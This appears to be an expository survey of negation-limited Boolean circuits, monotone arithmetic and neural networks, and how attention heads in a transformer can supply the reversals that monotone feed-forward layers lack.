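- If the middle value is 0, all the later values are 0, so their opposites are 1. Only the earlier half is still unknown.
- Use AND and OR gates to send the unknown half to a smaller circuit of the same kind.

With 1,023 bits, the first NOT gate leaves 511 values unknown, the second leaves 255, and so on until the tenth determines the last one. The same procedure uses two NOT gates for three bits, as in the puzzle.

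The rebuilt circuit has at most twice as many gates as the original, plus on the order of N² log² N gates for the inverter. *Improved construction of negation-limited circuits* (Beals, 1995) reduced the inverter to order N log N gates while keeping its depth at order log N. The inverter is then a small part of the total when a large circuit has a modest number of inputs.

The share of a circuit's gates that are monotone is therefore a poor guide to what the circuit can compute. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 inputs and a million gates, of which ten are NOT gates. More than 99.99 percent of its gates are monotone, yet a circuit of this kind can compute anything that an unrestricted circuit a little under half its size can, if the inverter is small. But the ten NOT gates have to be in the right places, and the rest of the circuit has to be organized around counting ones. Fischer's theorem guarantees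 that such a circuit exists but gives no reason to think that training would find it.

### Approximation and learning

A circuit that may make occasional mistakes needs fewer NOT gates, but not many fewer. In a random string of 1,000 bits, the number of ones is between 459 and 541 about 99 percent of the time. A circuit can output 0 whenever the count is outside that range and still be right on about 99 percent of inputs. Its output then falls at most 42 times, so six NOT gates are enough instead of nine. *Learning circuits with few negations* (Blais, Canonne and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to show that about ½ log N NOT gates are enough to approximate any function of N bits. It also proves that almost every function needs about that many, even if the circuit may be wrong on 1 percent of inputs.

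They also study how hard it is to learn an unknown function from randomly chosen inputs and their correct outputs. If a circuit with t NOT gates can compute the function, their algorithm reaches error ε in time N^(O(2^t √N / ε)), so each additional NOT gate doubles the exponent in this bound. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least 2^(Ω(2^t √N / ε)) queries, even if it can choose which inputs to ask about. (Ω means "at least a constant times".) A particular function with several NOT gates may still be easy to learn. The lower bound applies only when t is at most log N / 28, so it covers circuits with one NOT gate only when N is at least 2²⁸, about 268 million.

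### Just below the full number

Circuits for matching need exponential size with no NOT gates but only polynomial size with about log N of them. Because the NOT gates are so few, adding a single one must at some point reduce the required size by an exponential factor.

Which NOT gate makes the difference depends on the function. Sung and Tanaka show that some functions have polynomial-size circuits with log(N + 1) NOT gates but need exponential size with one fewer. The first NOT gate can also matter greatly, at least for depth. *Depth Lower Bounds against Circuits with Sparse Orientation* (2014) proves that a circuit with one NOT gate can compute some monotone function in depth of order (log N)², while monotone circuits for that function need depth that grows faster than any power of log N. The proof does not give an explicit example.

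*Testing $k$-Monotonicity* (2016) cites Benjamin Rossman's proof that about ½ log N NOT gates can be too few for circuits whose depth is of order log N. Work on circuits of any depth has concentrated on detecting cliques. A graph with n vertices has about n²/2 possible edges, each with its own input bit, so Fischer's number comes to about 2 log n NOT gates.

Amano and Maruoka (1998; journal version 2005) proved in *A superpolynomial lower bound for a circuit computing the clique function* that polynomial-size circuits with at most (1/6) log log n NOT gates cannot compute the clique function on graphs with n vertices. This was the first such result for clique that let the number of NOT gates grow with n, but the number grows so slowly that it does not reach one until the graph has 2⁶⁴ vertices.

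In November 2026 Bruno Andrades proved a much stronger bound in *Circuit complexity of CLIQUE with a logarithmic negation budget*. A polynomial-size circuit that detects cliques containing half the vertices needs at least ½ log n − log log n − c NOT gates, where c is a constant. For 2⁶⁴ vertices this is 26 − c, compared with Fischer's number of 127.

The proof starts from a lemma by Amano and Maruoka. Suppose a circuit with t NOT gates computes a monotone function, and changing one input bit from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. If no NOT gate changes its value, we can replace the NOT gates with constants, and the resulting monotone circuit also goes from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the part of the circuit that feeds the first NOT gate to change, with earlier NOT gates replaced by constants, is a monotone circuit that goes from 0 to 1. Over all choices of constants, there are 2^(t+1) − 1 of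 these monotone circuits, none larger than the original. Each time a new edge completes a clique, at least one of them must go from 0 to 1.

To create many such moments, Andrades reuses the graphs with k − 1 groups from the earlier clique proof, but makes the groups nearly equal in size and includes every edge between different groups. Adding one edge inside a group completes a clique of k vertices. Andrades sets k to about n/2 and considers about √n / log n graph sizes, leaving the remaining vertices in each case without edges.

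A small monotone circuit can respond to the extra edge at only a few of these sizes. If it accepts a graph after the extra edge is added, it also accepts the full clique on the same vertices, which has more edges. It must then accept the grouped graph of the next larger size almost as often. Otherwise, it could be turned into a small circuit for matching, which Rao's lower bound rules out. The connection to matching is that no group here has more than two vertices, so the missing edges of a grouped graph form a matching. Each success therefore raises the rate at which the circuit accepts larger grouped graphs, and it can't respond to the extra edge in graphs that it already accepts. The rate cannot exceed 1, and the success probabilities over all the sizes add up to at most 2. Handling every size therefore takes at least about √n / (2 log n) monotone circuits. There are only 2^(t+1) − 1 of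 these circuits, so t must be at least about ½ log n − log log n.

Andrades found this proof without AI, except for help searching the literature. He then asked a language model to improve the result without showing it his proof, and the model raised the bound to (1 − o(1)) log n. Kardeş independently obtained a bound of the same form in 2026. When Andrades gave a model both his own proof and the earlier AI proof, it combined their ideas and reached a bound of (2 − o(1)) log n.

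If someone showed that no polynomial-size circuit with ⌈log(N + 1)⌉ NOT gates can detect cliques in a graph with N possible edges, that would prove P ≠ NP. By Fischer's theorem, any polynomial-size circuit can be rebuilt with that many NOT gates and stay polynomial in size, so the result would rule out polynomial-size circuits with any number of NOT gates. Every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits, so clique, which is in NP, would not be in P.

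The new bound for clique has the right constant in front of log n, but it is no evidence that clique is hard for general circuits. It falls slightly short of the full number of NOT gates, and Kardeş also proved, as mentioned earlier, that even some functions with polynomial-size circuits need almost that many. Andrades expects the remaining lower-order terms to be the hard part.

### Circuits of constant depth

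In Fischer's inverter, each NOT gate depends on the results of the earlier ones. A constant-depth circuit cannot contain a long sequence of dependent gates, so it needs many more NOT gates in parallel.

Santha and Wilson (1991) showed in *Polynomial size constant depth circuits with a limited number of negations* that Markov's number is still enough at depth of order log N. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can need more. For them, N^ε NOT gates are enough for any fixed ε > 0, but for some functions any number that grows more slowly than every power of N is too few. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can need nearly as many NOT gates as there are inputs, N divided by a power of log N.

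In *On Negation-Limited Circuit Complexity*, Sung (1998) calculates the exact minimum for inverters made of threshold gates. All weights are non-negative, but some gates are reversed, meaning they output 1 when the weighted sum is below the threshold. The table applies Sung's formula to 1,000 input bits.

| Depth of the circuit | Reversed gates needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 62 |
| 4 | 28 |
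| 6 | 15 |
| 11 | 10 |

The numbers shrink so quickly because the effects of reversed gates multiply across successive layers but only add within a layer. A layer with v reversed gates can multiply d + 1 by at most v + 1. Ten layers with one reversed gate each allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 falls, but ten reversed gates in a single layer allow only ten.

With 62 reversed gates, the circuit in effect writes the number of ones as two digits in base 32. The 31 reversed gates in the first layer test whether the count is below 32, 64 and so on up to 992. The 31 in the second layer find the remainder when the count is divided by 32. A final layer of ordinary threshold gates combines these results with the input bits to produce the 1,000 complements.

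Constant-depth circuits are the case closest to transformers, because they can reproduce a transformer with a fixed number of layers. So in a partly monotone network, the total number of reversals matters, as do the number of layers that contain them and whether later reversals can build on earlier ones.

### One subtraction in arithmetic circuits

Neural networks work with numbers that have many possible values, and in arithmetic a single sign reversal can be enough to restore full power. An arithmetic circuit computes a polynomial by adding and multiplying its inputs and constants. It is monotone if it uses no subtraction and no negative constants, so it can only compute polynomials without negative coefficients.

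Leslie Valiant proved in 1980 that some of these polynomials have polynomial-size circuits with subtraction, but need at least 2^(c√n) gates without it, where n is the number of variables and c a positive constant. He also showed that one subtraction is always enough. The trick is to represent every intermediate value as a difference p − q and to compute p and q separately, without subtracting. Two such values can be added and multiplied as follows:

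- (p − q) + (r − s) = (p + r) − (q + s)
- (p − q) × (r − s) = (pr + qs) − (ps + qr)

The bracketed expressions on the right contain no minus signs, so the circuit can do all subtraction in the last step. This takes at most six gates for each original gate.

Valiant's trick cannot work with bits, because a single NOT gate lets the output fall only once as inputs switch from 0 to 1. The difference between two growing numbers can rise and fall many times, depending on which is growing faster. If p takes the values 1, 3, 4, 6 and q takes the values 0, 1, 3, 4, both only rise, but p − q takes the values 1, 2, 1, 2. So two parts of a model can each be monotone and the model can still be very non-monotone if a later part subtracts one from the other.

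Later work made the gap larger and the circuits simpler. Chattopadhyay, Datta and Mukhopadhyay showed in 2021 that the circuit with subtraction can have just three layers, though their lower bound for monotone circuits was only about 2^(n^(1/4)). In December 2025, Cavalar and colleagues achieved the strongest possible kind of gap, also with three layers. Their polynomial in n variables needs only O(n³) gates with subtraction but at least 2^(Ω(n)) without it.

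Their polynomial comes from a well-connected graph with n/2 vertices and few edges at each vertex. Each vertex has two variables, one for "marked" and one for "unmarked". Each choice of which vertices to mark gives one term, the product of the corresponding variables. The coefficient of that term is (e − 1)², where e is the number of edges with both ends marked. For example, if three vertices are in a row with an edge between neighbors, marking all three gives e = 2 and a coefficient of 1. Marking only the first two gives e = 1, so the coefficient is 0 and the term disappears.

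With subtraction, a circuit can use the expansion (e − 1)² = e² + 1 − 2e. It computes three sums over all markings, with coefficients e², 1 and 2e. The sum with coefficient 1 is the product, over all vertices, of (marked + unmarked). The sum with coefficient 2e needs one similar product for each edge, and the sum with coefficient e² needs one for each pair of edges. The graph has on the order of n edges, so there are about n² products of up to n/2 factors each, which explains the n³. A single subtraction at the end removes every term with e = 1.

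A monotone circuit cannot remove a term it has produced, so it has to build all the other terms, of which there can be exponentially many, without ever creating one with e = 1. Cavalar and colleagues prove that this takes exponentially many gates, using a known lower bound on how much two parties must communicate to find out whether their sets overlap.

A similar gap holds for polynomials whose terms multiply only a fixed number k of variables. One such polynomial can be computed with O(n log² n) gates if subtraction is allowed, which is nearly linear in the input size. Without subtraction, it takes at least (n/k)^(Ω(k)) gates, so the number of gates needed to avoid one subtraction grows quickly with k.

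## Proofs about networks with non-negative weights

The circuit theorems apply most directly to networks of threshold gates, whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Most modern networks pass continuous values between neurons, and the limits imposed by non-negative weights then depend on the activation function. With ReLU, many monotone functions cannot be represented by a network of any size. Other activations can represent all of them, but some functions still require exponentially many neurons.

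### ReLU and convexity

A ReLU network with non-negative weights computes only convex functions, because adding convex functions with non-negative weights or taking the larger of two gives another convex function. A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex function never passes below the graph.

For the square root, Mikulincer and Reichman put a number on the error: any monotone ReLU network misses √x by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose a convex function g stays within c of √x. Then g(0) is at most c and g(1) is at most 1 + c, and convexity gives

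g(¼) ≤ ¾ g(0) + ¼ g(1) ≤ ¼ + c

But the square root of ¼ is ½, so g(¼) is at least ½ − c. Both bounds can hold only if c is at least 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 has exactly this error, so adding more neurons cannot improve on it.

*On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that monotone ReLU networks can neither compute nor closely approximate the maximum of two numbers, even though it is both monotone and convex. In such a network, raising an input can switch neurons on but never off. A small increase in one input therefore has at least as much effect when the other inputs are high as when they are low. But a small increase in x₁ raises the maximum of x₁ and x₂ by the same amount when x₂ is lower than x₁, and has no effect when x₂ is higher.

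We can measure the conflict at the corners of the unit square. In a monotone ReLU network F, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 must add at least as much when x₂ is 1 as when x₂ is 0:

F(1,1) − F(0,1) ≥ F(1,0) − F(0,0)

For the maximum, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. To satisfy the inequality, the four values have to change by a total of at least 1, so at least one of them is off by ¼ or more. Bakaev and colleagues show that the average error over the whole square also stays above a positive constant.

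On bits, the maximum is OR, so a monotone ReLU network cannot output OR, although it can output AND as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Adding a threshold after the last layer removes this limit on bits. The test x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 computes OR, and any monotone Boolean function can be computed by testing whether a sum of AND neurons is at least 1, though this may take exponentially many neurons.

A cut-off helps less when inputs are real numbers. If a convex score is below the cut-off at two points, it is also below the cut-off halfway between them. If a bank scores applicants with a monotone ReLU network and rejects one with an income of 60 and no years in the job, and another with an income of 20 and ten years, it must also reject one with an income of 40 and five years. The bank therefore cannot use such a network to accept only applicants with a balance of income and time in the job.

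### How much depth the restriction costs

An input-convex network is slightly less restricted. It may put negative weights on the original inputs, but nowhere else. That is enough for the maximum:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Input-convex networks can compute every convex function made of finitely many flat pieces, but they no longer guarantee monotonicity and can need many layers. Bakaev and colleagues proved that an input-convex network needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. Brunck and colleagues proved in 2026 that an unrestricted ReLU network needs only two hidden layers to compute this or any other continuous function made of flat pieces.

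Fully monotone networks have a similar problem even with functions they can compute. One example is the water level in a tank that starts empty. The level changes by some amount each day, positive or negative, but cannot fall below zero. With changes of 3, −5 and 4, the level is 3, then 0, then 4. The level after n days is max(0, xₙ + the level the day before), where xₙ is the change on day n, so a monotone ReLU network can compute it with one hidden layer per day. Bakaev and colleagues show that no monotone ReLU network can compute it with fewer than n hidden layers, however wide.

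The gap in depth can be large with as few as three inputs. For every k, Bakaev and colleagues construct a convex function of three inputs that an unrestricted network can compute with two hidden layers but an input-convex network needs more than k hidden layers to compute.

### Activations that restore every monotone function

ReLU only bends upward. Its reflection, min(0, z), also never decreases, but it bends downward. A single reflected neuron already improves on the 1/8 limit for the square root:

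x/2 + 7/16 + min(0, 3x/2 − 3/8)

This formula has no negative weights and stays within 1/16 of √x on the whole interval.

Sartor and colleagues generalize the idea by proving that four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function if the layers alternate between an activation and its reflection. The activation must be non-decreasing and level off on at least one side, as ReLU does. Using ReLU in every layer has the same effect if all weights are non-positive and the number of layers is even. Each layer is then non-increasing, and two non-increasing layers in a row form a non-decreasing function. The sigmoid needs no alternation, because its reflection is the sigmoid minus 1, and biases can cancel that constant.

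An older design, Joseph Sill's monotonic network of 1997, also mixes the two kinds of bend. It divides a layer of weighted sums into groups, takes the maximum within each group and then takes the minimum over the groups. Sill proved that such networks can approximate every monotone function. The square-root formula above is a small example, since it equals the minimum of the two lines 2x + 1/16 and x/2 + 7/16.

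The table compares these options. Maxout neurons, which return in the polytope results below, output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Network | Monotone functions it can approximate |
|---|---|
| ReLU, non-negative weights | some convex ones, but not the maximum |
| Maxout, non-negative weights | all convex ones |
| Input-convex | all convex ones, without guaranteeing monotonicity |
| ReLU alternating with its reflection | all |
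| Sigmoid, non-negative weights | all |
| Minimum of maximums | all |
| Threshold gates, non-negative weights | all, with four layers |

### Threshold networks with two layers and with four

Unrestricted threshold networks need only two layers, counting the output layer, to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Mikulincer and Reichman show that monotone ones need more. Their example asks a network to fit three points:

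| Input | Required output |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 |

None of the points (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is above another, so some monotone function is positive at (1, 1) and 0 at the other two. Suppose a first-layer neuron with non-negative weights a and b and threshold t is on at (1, 1), so that a + b ≥ t. If a ≥ b, then 2a ≥ a + b, so the neuron is also on at (2, 0). Otherwise, it is on at (0, 2) for the same reason. Every neuron that contributes to the output at (1, 1) therefore contributes as much at one of the other points. The outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) must add up to at least the output at (1, 1), so they cannot both be 0 if that output is positive.

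The argument assumes an output layer without a bias. With an output bias of −1, two neurons that test x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1 fit all three points, so this example no longer works, although Mikulincer and Reichman describe adding a bias as straightforward. Adding a fourth point, (0, 0) with required output 0, fixes the proof. Any neuron that is on at (0, 0) is on at all four points, so it only adds a constant, and the original argument applies to the remaining neurons.

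Four layers are enough for any consistent data. Given n data points with d inputs each, Mikulincer and Reichman build the network as follows:

1. The first layer has a neuron for each entry of each data point. It is on if the new input's matching entry is at least as high.
2. The second layer has a neuron for each data point. It is on if all d of that point's first-layer neurons are on, which means that the new input is at or above the data point.
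3. The third layer also has a neuron for each data point, in order of required output. It is on if the second-layer neuron for that point or any later one is on.
4. The output layer adds up the steps from each required output to the next.

The result is the highest required output among the data points at or below the new input. Suppose the bank wants scores of 5 for Ann (40, 3), 8 for Carla (50, 1) and 20 for Ben (55, 3). A new applicant with an income of 52 and four years in the job is above Ann and Carla but not Ben, so the network scores the applicant 8. The network uses (d + 2)n neurons, which is 12 here.

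The same construction approximates any continuous monotone function if the data points form a fine grid. Each input point lies between two corners of a grid cell. Because the function and the network are both monotone, their values at that point lie between the values at those corners, which are close together on a fine grid. For a function of d inputs whose slope is at most L, an error of ε takes (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d neurons. With a slope of 1 and an error of 0.01, that is 80,000 neurons for two inputs and about 10²⁶ for ten, although a particular function may need far fewer.

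Before this result, the best construction for threshold networks, by Hennie Daniels and Marina Velikova (2010), used d + 1 layers. They also found a monotone function of two inputs that a two-layer sigmoid network with non-negative weights can only approximate with an error of at least 1/8, however many neurons it has. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether three layers are enough for threshold networks.

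### More neurons to fit the same data

When n data points form a chain, each above the one before and each with a different required output, a monotone threshold network needs about n neurons in its first layer, no matter how many layers follow. A first-layer neuron that is on at one point stays on at all later ones. If no new neuron turns on between two neighboring points, the later layers receive the same signals for both, so the network gives the same output for both.

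In an unrestricted network, neurons can switch on and off repeatedly along the chain, and combinations of a few neurons can identify many points. Mikulincer and Reichman cite constructions in which the number of neurons grows like √n if the points are not too close together. A million points would then need on the order of a thousand neurons instead of a million.

This bound depends on neurons that output only 0 or 1. A sigmoid neuron has a slightly different value at each point of the chain, so a single one could be enough to distinguish the points if later layers are sensitive to small differences.

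### An exponential gap for threshold networks

Mikulincer and Reichman also prove that some monotone functions need exponentially more threshold neurons when weights must be non-negative. They start from the graph quantity that Tardos used, which is hard to compute with monotone circuits but easy with NOT gates. Circuits work on bits, while the network should accept any numbers between 0 and 1, so the proof connects circuits to networks in three steps.

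The first step is to extend the function from bits to all numbers between 0 and 1 by treating each input as a probability. If xᵢ is 0.3, then bit i is 1 with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the extended function is the average output over these random bits. The extension of AND is x₁x₂, and that of OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. For the matching function, each input is the probability that a worker can do a job, and the output is the probability that a perfect matching exists. The extension agrees with the original function when every input is 0 or 1, and if the original is monotone, raising an input never lowers the extension's output.

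Second, an unrestricted network can approximate the extension with polynomially many neurons. A randomized method would draw many sets of random bits, run the fast circuit on each and average the results. A network has no source of randomness, but Mikulincer and Reichman show that one fixed list of random bits, built into the network, works for every input.

Third, suppose a small monotone network could approximate the extension with an error below ½ everywhere. When the inputs are bits, the correct outputs are whole numbers, so rounding the network's output would give the exact answer. The theorem mentioned in the first section then lets us replace each threshold neuron with non-negative weights by a small circuit of AND and OR gates. The result would be a small monotone circuit for Tardos's function, but no such circuit exists.

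The replacement increases the size only polynomially, which changes a constant in the exponent. The argument also works for other functions, so newer circuit bounds give bounds on networks too. A monotone threshold network needs 2^(d^(1/3 − o(1))) neurons to compute the full-rank function of Cavalar and colleagues on d inputs. The recent circuit bounds of Rao (2026) and others also give an exponential gap for matching.

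The proof requires an error below ½ at every point, and it uses only the corners of the cube. A smaller monotone network might be wrong at those corners and still have a low average error. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether the gap persists for squared error, which is closer to what training minimizes.

### Bounds from optimization problems

Other proofs use real numbers from the start. Suppose each worker–job pair has a value, and the network must output the highest total value of any matching. This function is convex because it is the maximum of sums, one for each matching, and monotone because raising a pair's value cannot lower the highest total.

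Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, connect such functions with linear programming, the problem of minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. For example, we can replace a neuron that outputs z = max(a, b) with the inequalities z ≥ a and z ≥ b, and then minimize the network's output. Because all later weights are non-negative, raising z above the maximum never lowers the output, so some optimal solution has z equal to the maximum. This fails with a negative weight, because the program could then lower the output without limit by raising z.

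A monotone network with s maxout neurons yields a linear program with about 2s inequalities. Any problem that needs exponentially many inequalities therefore needs an exponentially large monotone network. Hertrich and Loho show that the same holds for input-convex networks.

Each matching corresponds to a point, with one coordinate for each pair, and these points span a polytope, a shape with flat sides. In 2017 Thomas Rothvoß proved that describing this polytope takes exponentially many inequalities if any two people may pair up, even if the description uses extra variables. Hertrich and Loho therefore obtain an exponential lower bound on the size of monotone and input-convex networks for the matching problem, although Jack Edmonds had found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 1965.

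They could not show that unrestricted networks do better. If the inputs are bits, any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into a polynomial-size network. A network that must be exactly right for all real inputs may need to be larger, and nobody knows whether polynomial size is enough for an unrestricted network of this kind to compute the best total value of a matching.

In *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates*, Hertrich and Stargalla (2026) supply the missing comparison using a different problem. The network's input is a value for each one-way road between n towns, one of which is the capital. A valid set of roads has exactly one road leaving each town except the capital, and following these roads from any town leads to the capital. The network must output the highest total value of any valid set. An unrestricted network needs only O(n³) neurons, while monotone and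 input-convex maxout networks need 2^(Ω(n)).

The small network depends on subtraction. Hertrich and Stargalla start from a known circuit that uses addition, multiplication and division to multiply the road values within each valid choice and add up the products. They replace addition with maximum, multiplication with addition, and division with subtraction. The resulting circuit computes the best total, and an ordinary neural network can carry out each of its operations.

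Hertrich and Stargalla also prove a 2^(Ω(n)) bound for monotone networks that match n workers to n jobs. This bound can't be derived from linear programs, since about n² inequalities describe the problem. The proof instead splits what a small network computes into a few simple pieces. In the simplest version, which allows only maximum and addition, each piece assigns a fixed group of k workers to a fixed group of k jobs and the other workers to the other jobs. For 20 workers and k = 10, a piece covers only one in 184,756 of all perfect matchings, so covering them all takes a great many pieces. Neurons can also multiply by fractions, which might allow more efficient pieces, and most of the new work is ruling that out.

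Hertrich and Stargalla ask whether the road problem is an isolated case. Their bounds, like those of Hertrich and Loho, apply to neurons with convex activation functions. A network with reflected activations can also take minimums, and the translation into a linear program no longer works.

### Whether a better activation avoids the exponential cost

Reflected activations, sigmoids and Sill's minimums all recover the functions that monotone ReLU networks lose. They might also allow smaller networks to compute hard functions, because graded signals carry more information than bits. Work from the 1990s on monotone real circuits already settles the sigmoid case for Tardos's function, although Mikulincer and Reichman thought it would need new ideas, at least for matching.

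A monotone real circuit receives bits and outputs a bit, but its gates may pass arbitrary real numbers to each other and compute any non-decreasing function of their inputs. Pudlák (1997), in *Lower bounds for resolution and cutting plane proofs and monotone computations*, extended an exponential bound for monotone Boolean circuits to this model to show that certain logical proofs must be very long. According to *Symmetric Approximation Arguments* (1999), Armin Haken and Stephen Cook did the same with a different method. Jukna (1999), in *Combinatorics of Monotone Computations*, then found a general test for hardness and applied it to Tardos's function. On graphs with m vertices, circuits with two-input gates need at least exp(c·m^(1/4)) gates to compute it, for some constant c > 0.

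This theorem covers neural networks if we can build a neuron from two-input gates, which is simple for a weighted sum. For a neuron with three inputs:

- The first gate computes p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.
- The second gate computes σ(p + w₃x₃ + b).

Both gates are non-decreasing if the weights are non-negative and σ never decreases. A neuron with r inputs can be replaced by at most r gates. A network with s neurons and N inputs therefore becomes a circuit with at most s(s + N) gates, plus one at the end to turn the output into a bit. If computing a function requires an exponentially large circuit of this kind, it also requires an exponentially large network.

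The bound thus holds for every non-decreasing activation, including ReLU, the sigmoid and their reflections, and each neuron can use a different one. It also holds for maxout neurons and for Sill's networks, since a maximum or minimum of many numbers can likewise be computed two at a time. Unrestricted sigmoid networks need only polynomial size for Tardos's function because they are at least as powerful as threshold circuits, as *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) notes. *Proofs, Circuits, and Communication* (2022), a survey by de Rezende, Göös and Robere, lists matching among the functions with real-circuit bounds.

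Real numbers help so little here because the proof depends only on the order of the values, not on the differences between them. Let u be an input to the network for which the correct output is 0, and v one for which it is 1. Say a gate separates u from v if its value is lower on u than on v. The last gate must separate every such pair. Suppose none of a gate's inputs separates u from v. Then each of those inputs is at least as high on u as on v, and because the gate is non-decreasing, so is its output. A gate can therefore separate only pairs that at least one of its inputs already separates.

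In online notes titled *real circuits*, Jukna remarks that the key step is the only place where the proof uses monotonicity. The rest of the proof counts how many difficult test inputs each gate can handle. A negative weight invalidates the key step, because if a bit is 1 on u and 0 on v, the bit does not separate them, but 1 minus the bit does.

The theorem is stronger because arbitrary monotone gates are very powerful. *Monotone real circuits are more powerful than monotone boolean circuits* (Rosenbloom, 1997) showed that circuits of these gates can compute any slice function with a number of gates proportional to the number of input bits. Ordinary circuits need exponentially many gates for most slice functions, even with NOT. Rosenbloom's circuit computes two weighted sums that together identify the input. For three bits, the weights are 17, 18 and 20 in one sum and 15, 14 and 12 in the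 other. If only the first bit is on, the sums are 17 and 15; if only the third is on, they are 20 and 12. Switching from the first input to the second raises one sum and lowers the other, so the two pairs of sums are incomparable, as the inputs would be if each bit came with its complement.

The last gate can then assign any output to each input with the right number of ones, like a table with exponentially many entries. An ordinary neuron cannot do this, because it applies a one-variable activation to a single sum. Yet even circuits with such gates need exponential size to compute Tardos's function.

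Therefore, no choice of non-decreasing activation can prevent the exponential increase in network size for large inputs. But like the Boolean bounds, this bound is weak at practical sizes. For N input bits, the exponent grows like N^(1/8), which is less than 6 for a million bits.

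## What unrestricted attention restores in a transformer

The exponential lower bounds hold for every non-decreasing activation, provided no weight in the network is negative. In the transformer of Cooper and colleagues, the attention sublayers keep their negative weights, which are enough to recover nearly everything the restriction removes.

### How attention subtracts

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, write the output of one head, apart from biases, as

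P X W

X is a matrix with one token vector per row. P holds the attention weights, so each row of PX is a weighted average of the rows of X. W is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and its entries can be positive or negative.

The attention weights can only average the tokens' values, but W can negate the average. Suppose three tokens have the values 2, 4 and 6 in some coordinate, the attention weights are equal, and W multiplies by −1. The head outputs −4 for each token. The residual connection adds this to the tokens' own values, which become −2, 0 and 2.

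Making W non-negative would not make attention monotone, because a higher score for one token can still lower the output. If a head attends to two tokens, one with value 1 and score 0 and the other with value 0 and score x, its output is 1/(1 + eˣ), which is a soft NOT gate built without negative weights. Fixing the attention weights in advance is one sure way to prevent this, but then attention can no longer select which tokens to draw on.

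### XOR with monotone feed-forward sublayers

No monotone network can compute XOR, which equals x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND. A monotone sublayer can compute AND as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the network lacks only the subtraction.

Suppose a token's vector contains x₁, x₂, their sum and an empty coordinate. The first layer's feed-forward sublayer uses non-negative weights to write x₁ AND x₂ into the empty coordinate. In the second layer, the token attends only to itself, in a head whose matrix W has one non-zero entry. That entry multiplies the AND coordinate by −2, and the residual connection adds the result to the sum coordinate.

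| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | AND | Head's output | Sum after the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The construction uses one reversal, which is the number that Markov's theorem requires for XOR.

### Flipping a whole vector

When a token attends only to itself, the head's output is the token's vector v multiplied by W. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) uses this to show that a head can apply any linear map to each token separately. If W multiplies every coordinate by −2, the residual connection gives v − 2v = −v, so the vector changes sign.

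The first of several practical obstacles is that the head has to make each token attend to itself. Huben and Morris do this with extra coordinates that mark each token's position and add a bonus to its attention score for itself. If nothing else affects the scores, a bonus of 14 keeps about 99.9 percent of the attention weight on the token itself in a text of 1,024 tokens.

A head also has fewer internal dimensions than its input has coordinates. In the base version of BERT, an older language model, vectors have 768 coordinates and each of the 12 heads in a layer has 64 internal dimensions, according to *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026). One head can therefore flip at most 64 independent directions, though XOR needs only one. Flipping the entire vector would take all 12 heads.

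Normalization before attention causes a different problem because it rescales the vectors the head receives by an amount that varies from token to token. Multiplying by −2 then subtracts too much for some tokens and too little for others. The model can avoid this by representing each bit as a pair, (1, −1) for on and (−1, 1) for off. Every entry then has size 1 and the mean is always 0, so normalization has no effect.

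### Copying an ordinary transformer

Such pairs also remove the exponential increase in size. To copy an ordinary transformer whose feed-forward sublayers use ReLU and have weights of both signs, we store each coordinate twice, as x and −x. Where a hidden neuron has a weight of −2 on x, its copy has a weight of 2 on −x. Each copy therefore computes the same value as its original without negative weights.

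The weights that lead out of the hidden neurons also have both signs. Say a coordinate is 3, and the original sublayer would add 1 and subtract 5, for a result of −1. The monotone sublayer cannot subtract, so it adds twice the positive part to the first number of the pair and twice the negative part to the second:

(3, −3) → (3 + 2, −3 + 10) = (5, 7)

The correct value is now half the difference, (5 − 7)/2 = −1. In the next attention sublayer, a head in which each token attends to itself subtracts the average of the pair, 6, from both numbers:

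(5, 7) → (−1, 1)

This restores the pair for the next feed-forward sublayer. The other heads can compute half the difference through their own matrices, so the copy needs no extra layers. It has as many hidden neurons as the original, but its vectors are twice as long and it has some additional heads. The idea is the same as Valiant's for arithmetic circuits, except that the subtraction happens once per layer rather than only at the end.

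The exponential lower bounds for monotone networks therefore do not apply to a transformer in which only the feed-forward sublayers are monotone. The copy is exact only if no normalization comes before attention, and training is not guaranteed to find it. In the design of Cooper and colleagues, the feed-forward sublayers also act only along the directions fixed in advance, so those directions must include both halves of each pair.

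### How many reversals a stack of layers offers

According to *Power of Decision Trees with Monotone Queries* (2023), a circuit with k reversals (NOT gates) is equivalent to at most k + 1 yes-or-no questions asked in sequence. Each question is a monotone function of the input, but the choice of question can depend on the earlier answers. For XOR, the first question is whether both bits are on. If so, the output is 0. If not, the second question is whether at least one is on, and its answer is the output. In a transformer, each attention sublayer can reverse earlier answers and build on them.

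By the calculation behind Sung's table, 14 reversed gates spread over six layers are enough to invert 1,000 bits. T5-small, the model that Cooper and colleagues modified, has six encoder layers with eight heads each. If the heads divide its 512 coordinates equally, one head can flip 64 directions for every token in every layer, which is more reversals than the calculation requires.

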